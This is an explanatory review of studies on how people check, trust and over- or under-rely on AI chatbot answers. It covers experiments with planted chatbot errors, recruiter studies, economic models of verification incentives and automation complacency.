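Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions on a page with a built-in chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically, with working links to sources, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, got a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

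A button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, without an AI summary. People could also use any other website or chatbot. They earned £12.50 an hour, plus 10 pence for each right answer.

| Question | Right answer | Chatbot's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which investment firm committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025? | None | BlackRock |
| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname | French Guiana |
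| When did a country first recognize internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 |
| Which non-primates first recognized themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
| Which South American country is second to Brazil in plant diversity? | Colombia | Venezuela |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | The Champawat tigress | The *Anopheles* mosquito |

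The team took the first question from a public collection of searches that had defeated earlier chatbots. Newer models could answer most of the others, so the researchers wrote five questions of their own about facts on which sources conflict. For instance, French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, not a country. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, but the team counts France's 2009 decision as the first to recognize it as a basic human right. The researchers used the misleading answer that appeared most often in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

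### People who always look things up and people who never do

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI-written summary) for every one of the six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only 54 looked up some questions and not others. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened such a page. If each person had decided independently on each question with that probability, about 6 people would have opened pages for all six questions and about 2 for none.

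Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a page. The team had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, so people had little way to tell from an answer's appearance whether it needed checking. Trust in chatbots was strongly related to checking.

The paper reports these relationships as regression coefficients, which describe changes in odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance. A coefficient b multiplies the odds by eᵇ, where e is about 2.718. The last column below shows what that would do to somebody who started with a 50% chance:

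| Difference between two cases | Outcome | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Opens an ordinary web page | −2.72 | 0.07 | 6% |
| Chatbot right instead of wrong | Opens an ordinary web page | 0.02 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Question seems harder for the chatbot | Opens an ordinary web page | 0.41 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | Agrees with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | 67% |
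| Question seems harder for the chatbot | Agrees with a right answer | −1.55 | 0.2 | 18% |

"More" and "harder" here mean a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. For trust, that was 1.15 points on a seven-point scale.

The 6% in the first row exaggerates the difference between groups of people with more and less trust. The regression compares two participants who are equally inclined to open web pages apart from their trust, but participants' inclinations also varied enormously for other reasons. When a standard approximation is used to average over that variation, the extra trust is associated with a fall from 50% to about 30%.

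It also isn't clear that trust came before checking. Yazan and colleagues describe it as prior trust, but participants answered the trust questions at the end, after the chatbot had given them three wrong answers. Those who had looked everything up were the most likely to have noticed the errors. One participant explained that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which seems partly based on the previous twenty minutes. Participants do seem to have had the habit of checking beforehand, because they opened pages about as often on the last question as on the first. If they had learned to check during the experiment, the rate should have risen.

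Hardly anyone checked the chatbot's answers by following its links. Every prepared answer contained links, but they made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. A researcher who counted only those clicks would have concluded that almost nobody checked.

### Why web pages did not improve accuracy

People who opened more web pages did not answer more questions correctly. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Since the chatbot's wrong answers came from search results, someone who searched was likely to find a page with the same wrong answer. Wikipedia's entry on the most biodiverse countries, for example, ranked Venezuela above Colombia. People may also have opened more pages for difficult questions, which would hide any benefit from reading them.

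Yazan and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. That is plausible, and participants often wrote that they chose an answer because sources agreed on it. But the extension recorded only page addresses, so the team could not see what a page contained or how much of it participants read.

The result says little about checking whether a cited court case exists, since a lawyer doesn't have to weigh conflicting sources to settle that.

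Participants who consulted other AI sources more, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, tended to be more accurate. Someone one standard deviation above average in using such sources had about 1.3 times the average participant's odds of answering correctly. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted these sources more than usual. People who like comparing AI tools may also be more careful or better at searching, in which case telling others to open a second chatbot might achieve little.

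The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot was right, perhaps because a second AI tool reassured people who would otherwise have rejected a correct answer. When the first chatbot was wrong, the second did not reliably protect people from the error, which is unsurprising because the questions were chosen as ones AI systems tend to get wrong. Yazan and colleagues recommend other AI tools as an alternative way to verify answers, but their results only weakly support that advice.

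### A friendlier chatbot

The researchers assigned the warm chatbot at random, so its effect is easier to interpret than the effect of trust. Under their model, a typical participant has about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one. Both are well below the 80% of wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, though participants in this study had a search button and answered ambiguous trivia instead of sums with tempting wrong answers.

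The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a 7% increase in the odds of agreement to nearly a fourfold increase. Warmth also raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (it multiplied the odds by 1.9), and that result only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them, and there is little reason to think it has a special effect on agreement with errors.

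Warmth also did not measurably lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's answer may still choose another wrong one, so a change in agreement need not produce an equal change in accuracy. Yazan and colleagues call the influence subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone in their comments, four of whom counted it against the chatbot. But people often leave out things they noticed, so this is weak evidence that the influence was subconscious.

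### Doubting answers that were right

The paper counts some of the people who looked up every question as underreliant, because they distrusted chatbots and preferred web pages whatever the question. That seems unfair. Looking up a right answer before accepting it is not the same as rejecting it, and checking every answer was sensible because the chatbot was wrong half the time.

Participants did underrely on the chatbot. The fitted models imply that they rejected between a quarter and a third of the neutral chatbot's right answers. They did so far more often when they thought a question was too hard for it. These doubts helped when the chatbot was wrong but slightly reduced accuracy overall. Rejecting a right answer always loses a point, while rejecting a wrong one gains a point only if the participant then picks the right one from the other three, which guessing would do one time in three.

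The order of the questions matters here too, because people rated the difficulty after they had chosen an answer. Someone who found a contradictory web page may have rejected the chatbot first and then decided that the question had been too hard for it.

Participants who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds of a right answer fell by about a third for each standard deviation of familiarity. Participants who understood terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better, with odds about 1.5 times as high, but they were no more likely to look anything up. Perhaps they were better at judging conflicting sources, although the extension could not show this.

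### Who agrees to install a tracker

Most people who started the survey abandoned it after the introduction, which the researchers blame on the extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or comfortable with technology. They probably also checked more because they knew the researchers would see which pages they visited and because every question had a search button.

Some of the 63 people with no ordinary web pages in their records may still have looked things up. The extension let participants delete entries, and they could also have opened a separate browser window for privacy. On the other hand, the team had excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because it judged that they had made no real effort. This is normal practice in online experiments, but in a study of overreliance it also removes the clearest examples.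 The exact split between 82 and 63 would therefore be a poor estimate of how the public would divide, though these problems are less likely to have created the division itself.

### Clicks on Google's summaries

People see AI answers much more often in ordinary searches than in experiments. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that 57% of the 18,921 people the Reuters Institute surveyed in nine countries had come across AI in a search engine in the previous week. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of adults in the United States read AI Overviews.

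Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the best-known record of what people do after they see an AI summary. Pew obtained the March 2025 browsing histories of 900 American adults who had agreed to tracking, then repeated their 68,879 Google searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary. About 18% did. On those pages, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

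The summaries probably caused some of this difference, but the two groups of searches also differed. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a shop's name usually want to visit its website, while people who ask when a film came out may need only the date, which an ordinary results page often shows too. The April results may also differ from what people saw in March.

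### Why a missing click is not proof of reliance

People can ignore the links in a summary for many reasons other than believing it, such as not caring about the answer or having already found it elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports a YouGov survey of 19 countries in which 32% of people who used AI assistants for searching said they turned to them after trying other sources. These people may have done their checking before they read the AI answer.

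People may also check without clicking a link. The customer with the 104-panel contract contacted Wolf River Electric about the accusations, and in Pew's data that would have looked like someone leaving Google without following a link. Pew counted a session as over when a person left the browser for five seconds, which is long enough to open another app or pick up a phone. Pew also did not count a second Google search as a click, although most people in Yazan's experiment seem to have checked that way.

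People can also stop searching because they don't believe the answer. The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations* describes a British study for the Association of Online Publishers in which people often stopped at the AI's answer when it cited a source they trusted highly (35%), and almost as often when it cited one they strongly distrusted (32%). Those who distrusted the source had presumably dismissed the answer.

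Clicking on a link doesn't prove that someone checked the answer. The Brussels Times counts the 26% of people who click on a chatbot's links as checking its answers, but Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time* describes the same figure as the share who said they would click on at least one news link from ChatGPT. They may only have wanted to read more. The figure for an ordinary Google search was 41%, so most people wouldn't have clicked on a news link there either.

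Trust may even lead to more clicks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that in 2025, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This seems to contradict Yazan's finding that trusting people opened fewer web pages, but the two studies probably measured different things. People who like a summary may follow its links to learn more, while people who distrust it may skip it and do their own search.

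### What people say about their checking

Survey questions about checking are more direct, but the answers vary widely. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links. For *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), the American marketing firm Clear Spark Digital asked 2,127 adults how often they verified information from AI tools. The security company F-Secure (2026) asked a similar question about chatbots.

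| Survey | Frequent | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 33% always or often click | 28% rarely or never |
| Clear Spark Digital | 17% always verify | About 12% rarely or never |
| F-Secure | 30% regularly check | 36% rarely or never |

The share of people who rarely or never check is three times as high in F-Secure's survey as in Clear Spark's. The two companies used different wording and samples, and each sells services that such a finding could help promote. F-Secure also found that 89.5% of people considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility, so many must have felt some pressure to say they did it.

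The Reuters figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's. Another 37% of Reuters respondents said they sometimes clicked. Even if "always or often" meant only half the time and "sometimes" meant one time in ten, people would click about 20% of the time, compared with 1% in Pew's records. The studies covered different countries, and people who search a great deal may click less often, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some respondents may also have remembered clicks on ordinary results below the summary. Others probably remembered the few times they had checked something important.

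A similar gap appeared in Yazan's experiment. In their comments, 115 participants said they checked some answers, depending on the circumstances, but only 54 had opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not others. A few may have been thinking of other AI tools, or of what they do at home.

Survey figures can also make checking look rarer than it is. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 countries always or often clicked from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. However, only 9% used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those who could have clicked did so always or often. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to give verification as a reason for clicking. Google argues in court that users can verify a summary's sources, and The Decoder answers that they could but don't. That fairly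 describes the usual search, but it overlooks the minority of users who do check.

People who truthfully say in a survey that they check a chatbot's answers may still check them poorly. In Clear Spark's survey, 72% of AI users said they used Google to verify answers, but 41% said they asked the same AI tool a follow-up question. Yazan's data show a related pattern. People who trusted chatbots more wrote to the experiment's chatbot more often and visited other sources less.

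### Signs of overreliance in a log of clicks and keystrokes

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people work with a chatbot's text. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: a quiz that included ranking survival equipment by importance, a summary of an article, and a travel plan. The chatbot, based on GPT-4, inserted plausible errors into its answers. People could judge the quiz answers from general knowledge and compare the summary with the article, but they had to search online to check the travel advice.

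The software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of at least three seconds. The researchers grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how much the planted errors influenced each person's finished work. People who relied too heavily on the chatbot tended to skip the instructions at the start, return to its answers repeatedly, and copy whole sections with little editing. Those who avoided the errors read the task carefully first, worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and often changed the text they pasted.

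Copying whole sections is partly a sign of overreliance by definition, because the team measured overreliance by the errors in the finished work, and pasting a paragraph that contains an error adds that error to the work. The early reading is more informative, since it happens before the chatbot has made a mistake, but it may reflect general diligence or skill. The conditions also encouraged haste, since Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary.

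Some of the people who accepted the errors had hesitated first, asking the chatbot follow-up questions before using its answer anyway. They could truthfully say in a survey like Clear Spark's that they had verified the answer, even though a record of the pages they visited would show no check.

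## Recruiters who worked less when told their AI was better

In Yazan's experiment, the people who trusted chatbots most looked up the fewest answers. Trust tends to grow as a product improves, so when a developer reduces a chatbot's errors, fewer people may check for them. A more reliable model could therefore do more harm if checking falls faster than errors do.

### Fewer errors and fewer checks

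Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and its users check 80% of the answers. If every check finds the error, only the errors in the unchecked fifth get through, which is 4% of all answers. A new version gets 5% wrong, but users now check only 10% of the answers. They miss 90% of the errors, so 4.5% of all answers are wrong and undetected, slightly more than before, even though the new version makes a quarter as many errors.

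Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the share of wrong final answers as p(1 − q), where p is the probability that the AI errs and q is the probability that the person catches the error. Replacing model 1 with model 2 therefore lets more errors through when

p₂(1 − q₂) > p₁(1 − q₁), or (1 − q₂)/(1 − q₁) > p₁/p₂

The share of errors that people miss has to grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the missed share grows by a factor of 4.5, from 20% to 90%, while the error rate falls by a factor of 4.

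A better model can leave people with more mistakes only if they were catching errors before and now check less. Someone who catches half of a model's errors can at most double the share they miss, from 50% to 100%, so a model with less than half the errors will still leave them with fewer mistakes. People who never check benefit from every improvement. Many of the 63 participants who opened no ordinary web pages for Yazan were probably in that position, while the 82 who looked up every question had the most to lose by checking less.

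These are rates per answer. The total also depends on the number of answers people use, N, and the average loss from an undetected error, L:

harm = N · L · p(1 − q)

As models improve, people may use them more often and for work where errors matter more. Someone who goes from asking a chatbot for 10 facts a week to asking for 50 will end up with more undetected errors even if the rate of such errors falls by a factor of four. A lawyer who used an early chatbot to polish letters may let a better one draft a motion, where an invented case does far more harm than a clumsy sentence. But if people would otherwise have guessed, heavier use can mean more errors from the chatbot and fewer errors overall.

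*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. Incidents involving overreliance increased as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, and they remained a substantial share of the total. Growing use alone could produce that pattern, so we can't tell from it whether individual users became less careful.

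### A model of someone who decides whether to check

Even before chatbots, people worried that giving an AI too much authority could make humans put in less effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work on this problem by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) built a simple mathematical model of the idea and then tested it on recruiters.

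In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives the recruiter a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a is the machine's precision. At a = 1 every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score s is good:

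P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can follow the score or investigate, which always reveals the truth but subtracts C from the payoff. Investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake exceeds C, so the recruiter investigates when P(good | s) is between C and 1 − C.

If C = 0.2, the recruiter accepts a candidate unchecked once the odds of the candidate being good reach 4 to 1, which happens when (s/(1−s))^(a−1) = 4. Solving for s gives a threshold t = r/(1+r), where r = 4^(1/(a−1)). By symmetry, the recruiter rejects without checking anyone who scores below 1 − t. A bad candidate scores above t with probability (1−t)^a, and a good one scores below 1 − t with the same probability, so the rate of undetected errors is (1−t)^a.

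| Precision a | Errors if always followed | Share checked | Undetected errors | User's cost per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% | 16.0 |
| 2.5 | 18% | 39% | 4.3% | 12.1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 8.9 |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 1.2% | 2.4 |

The last column adds 1 for each error and 0.2 for each check. Undetected errors first rise, because the recruiter cuts back on checking faster than the machine improves, and then fall as the machine needs less checking. Dell'Acqua proves that accuracy follows a U-shape in general. The perfect accuracy at a = 1 is an artifact of assuming that checks never fail. He notes that the curve would look more like a J if checks could fail.

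The share of wrong decisions peaks at about 4.4%, when the machine alone would be wrong about one time in five. If an error is 50 times as bad as having to do a check, instead of five times, the share peaks later and at only 0.2%, when the machine alone would be wrong about 8% of the time. The leading chatbots' error rates on hard questions are roughly this size, so further improvement could in principle either raise or lower the share of wrong decisions.

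The user, however, is better off with each step down the table. Going from a = 1 to a = 2 saves 8 units of checking per 100 decisions and adds 4 errors, which is worthwhile for someone who does the checking and suffers all the harm from the errors. It is worse overall if each error also harms other people, such as a solar contractor who loses customers over a false accusation, more than it harms the user. Even outsiders benefit once the machine is good enough, since the error rate at a = 5 is less than a third of the rate at a = 2.

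Users would check more if they had to pay for the damage to others. If each error harms an outsider as much as it harms the user, and the user has to compensate the outsider, the user's loss from an error doubles while the effort of checking stays the same. At a = 2, undetected errors then fall from 4% to 1%. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, analyze a related model in which the manufacturer also chooses how accurate to make the AI, and the user's effort goes into judging the consequences of each decision. They find that full liability for the user works best if users judge the AI's accuracy correctly. If users overestimate it, they put in too little effort even when they are liable, and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake. Shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can then help.

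Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions. The proof again assumes that checks never fail, and the added accuracy takes more effort than it is worth to the user.

### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The experiment predates chatbots. The algorithms the recruiters worked with predicted a candidate's ability and wrote no text.

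Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding only whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey in which real people had taken a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which accuracy to expect. They also learned whether they had been right on each of the first 12 applications, eight of which they judged with the AI's help. The results come from the other 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

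Adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one gives these figures:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it would be as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work more as that the better one made them work less. The number of sections they opened in each application didn't differ significantly, so the extra seconds may have gone into puzzling over the recommendation rather than reading more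 about the candidate.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the measure that also counts how confident recruiters were, the gap is borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. The results suggest that an AI ten points more accurate brought the recruiters little or no benefit, but they don't establish that it led to worse decisions.

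Some of that benefit disappeared because recruiters rejected good advice. With a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so the table can be used to estimate how many right and wrong recommendations each group rejected. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about half of its wrong recommendations, but also about a fifth of its right ones. The same calculation suggests that recruiters with the 75% AI rejected 95% of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe because they got more than a quarter of decisions wrong on their own. This may be partly because the percentages for following the AI are regression estimates, not plain counts.

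Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes. More experienced recruiters gained less from this AI (11 points over working alone, compared with 17 for the others), apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgment. They gained more than the others from the 75% AI.

### Whether the recruiters should have been there at all

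Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but their interventions lowered that to 74%. Those with the 75% AI were about as accurate as the AI alone. Collins concludes that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than kept attentive.

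He also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the recruiters' behavior. The instructions for the better AI said that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" and that it had made "a few mistakes". Those for the weaker one said "well", "pleased" and "some mistakes". Any of these words could have affected how hard people worked. If the words were the cause, a company could give its staff the better AI with the more modest description and lose nothing. Collins would like someone to rerun the experiment with the words and numbers mixed. He expects that the difference in accuracy would vanish, but is more hopeful that the difference in time would remain.

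The recruiters also practiced on eight applications with the AI and could see how often it was right. But eight applications are too few to reliably tell 75% accuracy from 85%, so what they were told about the AI probably mattered more than the practice.

In the table, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters with none. Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that overstates the result, saying that those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

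Collins is right about the task Dell'Acqua set, in which the recruiters had little to add. But firms also have reason to keep a person involved because some applicants tailor their résumés to get past screening software. The experiment included no such applicants, so it can't show how much a recruiter's attention helps against them. A language model's fabrications are more like this second problem, because a person can search to find out whether a cited case exists, which the model's answer doesn't show.

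### The price of attention

An employer that wants staff to keep checking a reliable AI has to give them a reason to. Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a worker values at $1 and always finds any error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer. Checking earns the worker something only when the AI was wrong, so the bonus has to be at least $1 divided by the AI's error rate. That is $5 if the AI errs 20% of the time, $20 at 5% and $100 at 1%.

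The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. If workers care only about their average pay and the bonus is proportional to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy have the same problem, although the guaranteed growth is slower. Paying workers for catching errors that the employer has planted avoids the problem.

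Checking an AI less as it improves can be reasonable. As errors become rarer, the bonus needed to keep someone checking rises, but the damage that checking prevents falls at the same rate. An employer who would lose $30 from each error should pay for a $1 check when the AI errs 5% of the time, but not when it errs 1% of the time. Less checking becomes a problem when an error costs the employer a lot, say $10,000, and the worker almost nothing.

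*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies that mismatch. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. AI never makes the worker worse off, because the worker can still do the task by hand. But it can make the institution worse off, and the change can be sudden.

In their worked example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss. Assume the task takes effort worth 3 and the worker can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the AI succeeds half the time, the worker would lose 25% of 14, or 3.5, on average by delegating. That is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 60%, the loss falls to 2.1, so the worker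 delegates everything and the success rate drops from 75% to 60%. Delegating benefits the institution only once the AI succeeds about 72% of the time.

The problem in this example is the worker's incentives, not laziness or overconfidence. A worker who was good at finding the AI's errors might have delegated the task to it and checked the results, so the same AI can make one employee more valuable and another less.

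### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before people used chatbots to find references. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that some researchers use the term only when people monitor less than they should and perform worse as a result. The article also cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, which supports the assumption that q falls along with p. Even then, they detected fewer than when they did the task by hand. Complacency affects experts as well as novices.

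*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of aviation research, reports that when a system fails once in 10 million hours of use, its operators tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure and trust the system too much. Watching for such a rare failure is also difficult because attention declines over a long shift, however motivated the person is.

Still, a very reliable system can have a very good safety record even when its operators are complacent. If a system failed once in 10 million hours and its pilots caught none of the failures, it would still have a tenth as many undetected failures as a system that failed once in 1,000 hours and whose pilots caught 99.9% of them. Monitoring a reliable aid less may also be a reasonable adaptation. Some theorists infer this from models, described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact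 of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which people choose what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort of getting it.

Chatbots fail much more often than autopilots, and no alarm sounds or instrument drifts when they do. But someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually stop to check it, while a pilot can't stop mid-flight.

People who stop checking may also become worse at it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this as a balance between practice and forgetting. People learn from the AI's failures on the cases they work through themselves, and lose skill on the cases they leave to the machine. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of cases equal to

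h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If learning is twice as fast as forgetting, the share is 71% for an AI that fails 20% of the time and 91% for one that fails 5% of the time. So the more reliable the machine, the more practice people need away from it.

The effect depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers people who learn something from checking correct answers, and finds that the effect persists unless they learn as much from those as from finding errors. But it can become very small, and if people learn half as much from a correct answer as from an error, the two shares are 45% and 49%. A lawyer who reads a real judgment to confirm a citation presumably learns a good deal from it.

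### What later studies add

In a later medical study, people using language models did worse than the models did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem. They had to say what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were less likely to name one than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while every group of people, including the control group, was right about 43% of the time.

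This looks like the recruiters' problem but has different causes. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users also failed to adopt the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. Users who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about twice as well on this measure, which doesn't penalize extra guesses. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing between them.

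So the study offers little evidence of complacency and considerable evidence of underreliance. It also suggests that a model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor predictor of its users' accuracy. Llama 3 did best alone, at 99%, and Command R+ did worst, at 91%, yet Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in slightly more of the conversations. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, though Bean and colleagues warn that higher test scores might only widen the gap.

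*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how people react to reliability. Its 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

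People therefore use a tool more when they have seen it make fewer errors, and how much they use it is the N in the formula for total harm. For someone whose results matched the demonstration, a chance to use the tool was worth 45 cents with a 10% error rate and 25 cents with a 50% rate. The value fell by almost half, but bids fell by less than a quarter. Those who saw the best tool bid far less than it seemed to be worth, perhaps because they doubted their ability to write the instructions or disliked the risk. The experiment didn't measure how much people checked the tool's output.

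*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, found that teams failed to adopt correct advice in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and that wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The 1.7% figure isn't comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed, because it leaves out teams that were wrong to begin with. But when one AI agreed with a team's own wrong answer, the team passed up the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

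Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving people chatbots with different error rates and recording how often they open another source. The closest result for chatbots comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which found that people adjusted their reliance to a chatbot's quality only when they learned the true answers. Users who never discover a chatbot's errors won't notice that a new version makes fewer of them. They would keep checking as much as before, so reduced checking would not offset the improvement. The danger of reduced checking is greater when a company announces that its model is more accurate, or when users notice the improvement on easy questions and then check less on hard ones.

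Records of actual fabrications show opposite trends. The number of new court decisions in Charlotin's database fell in every quarter of 2026, while lawyers were using better models more often. In medical journals, the share of papers with invented references was still rising early that year, although models had kept improving. More authors using chatbots could explain the rise, even if each was as careful as before. Neither record shows how many people checked.

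### When it is right to defer

Deferring to the model is often best when the user's only alternative is their own opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with online volunteers on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the volunteers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%, so when exactly one of them was right, it was the model about three times in four. Using each side's confidence to decide which to believe raised accuracy by just 0.4 points.

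The researchers also showed volunteers the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which its confidence was lowest. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where the volunteers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People in this situation would do well to accept the answer and spend their time on something else, unless they can find a better-informed source.

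People are right not to check a calculator. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is very reliable, that it replaces one narrow skill and that its errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models don't yet meet these conditions, because their reliability varies by subject and people use them for reasoning and judgment in general. This is a good objection to trusting a chatbot with everything, but a weaker one to trusting it with a particular kind of question on which it has a good record, such as the capital of a country or the release date of a film.

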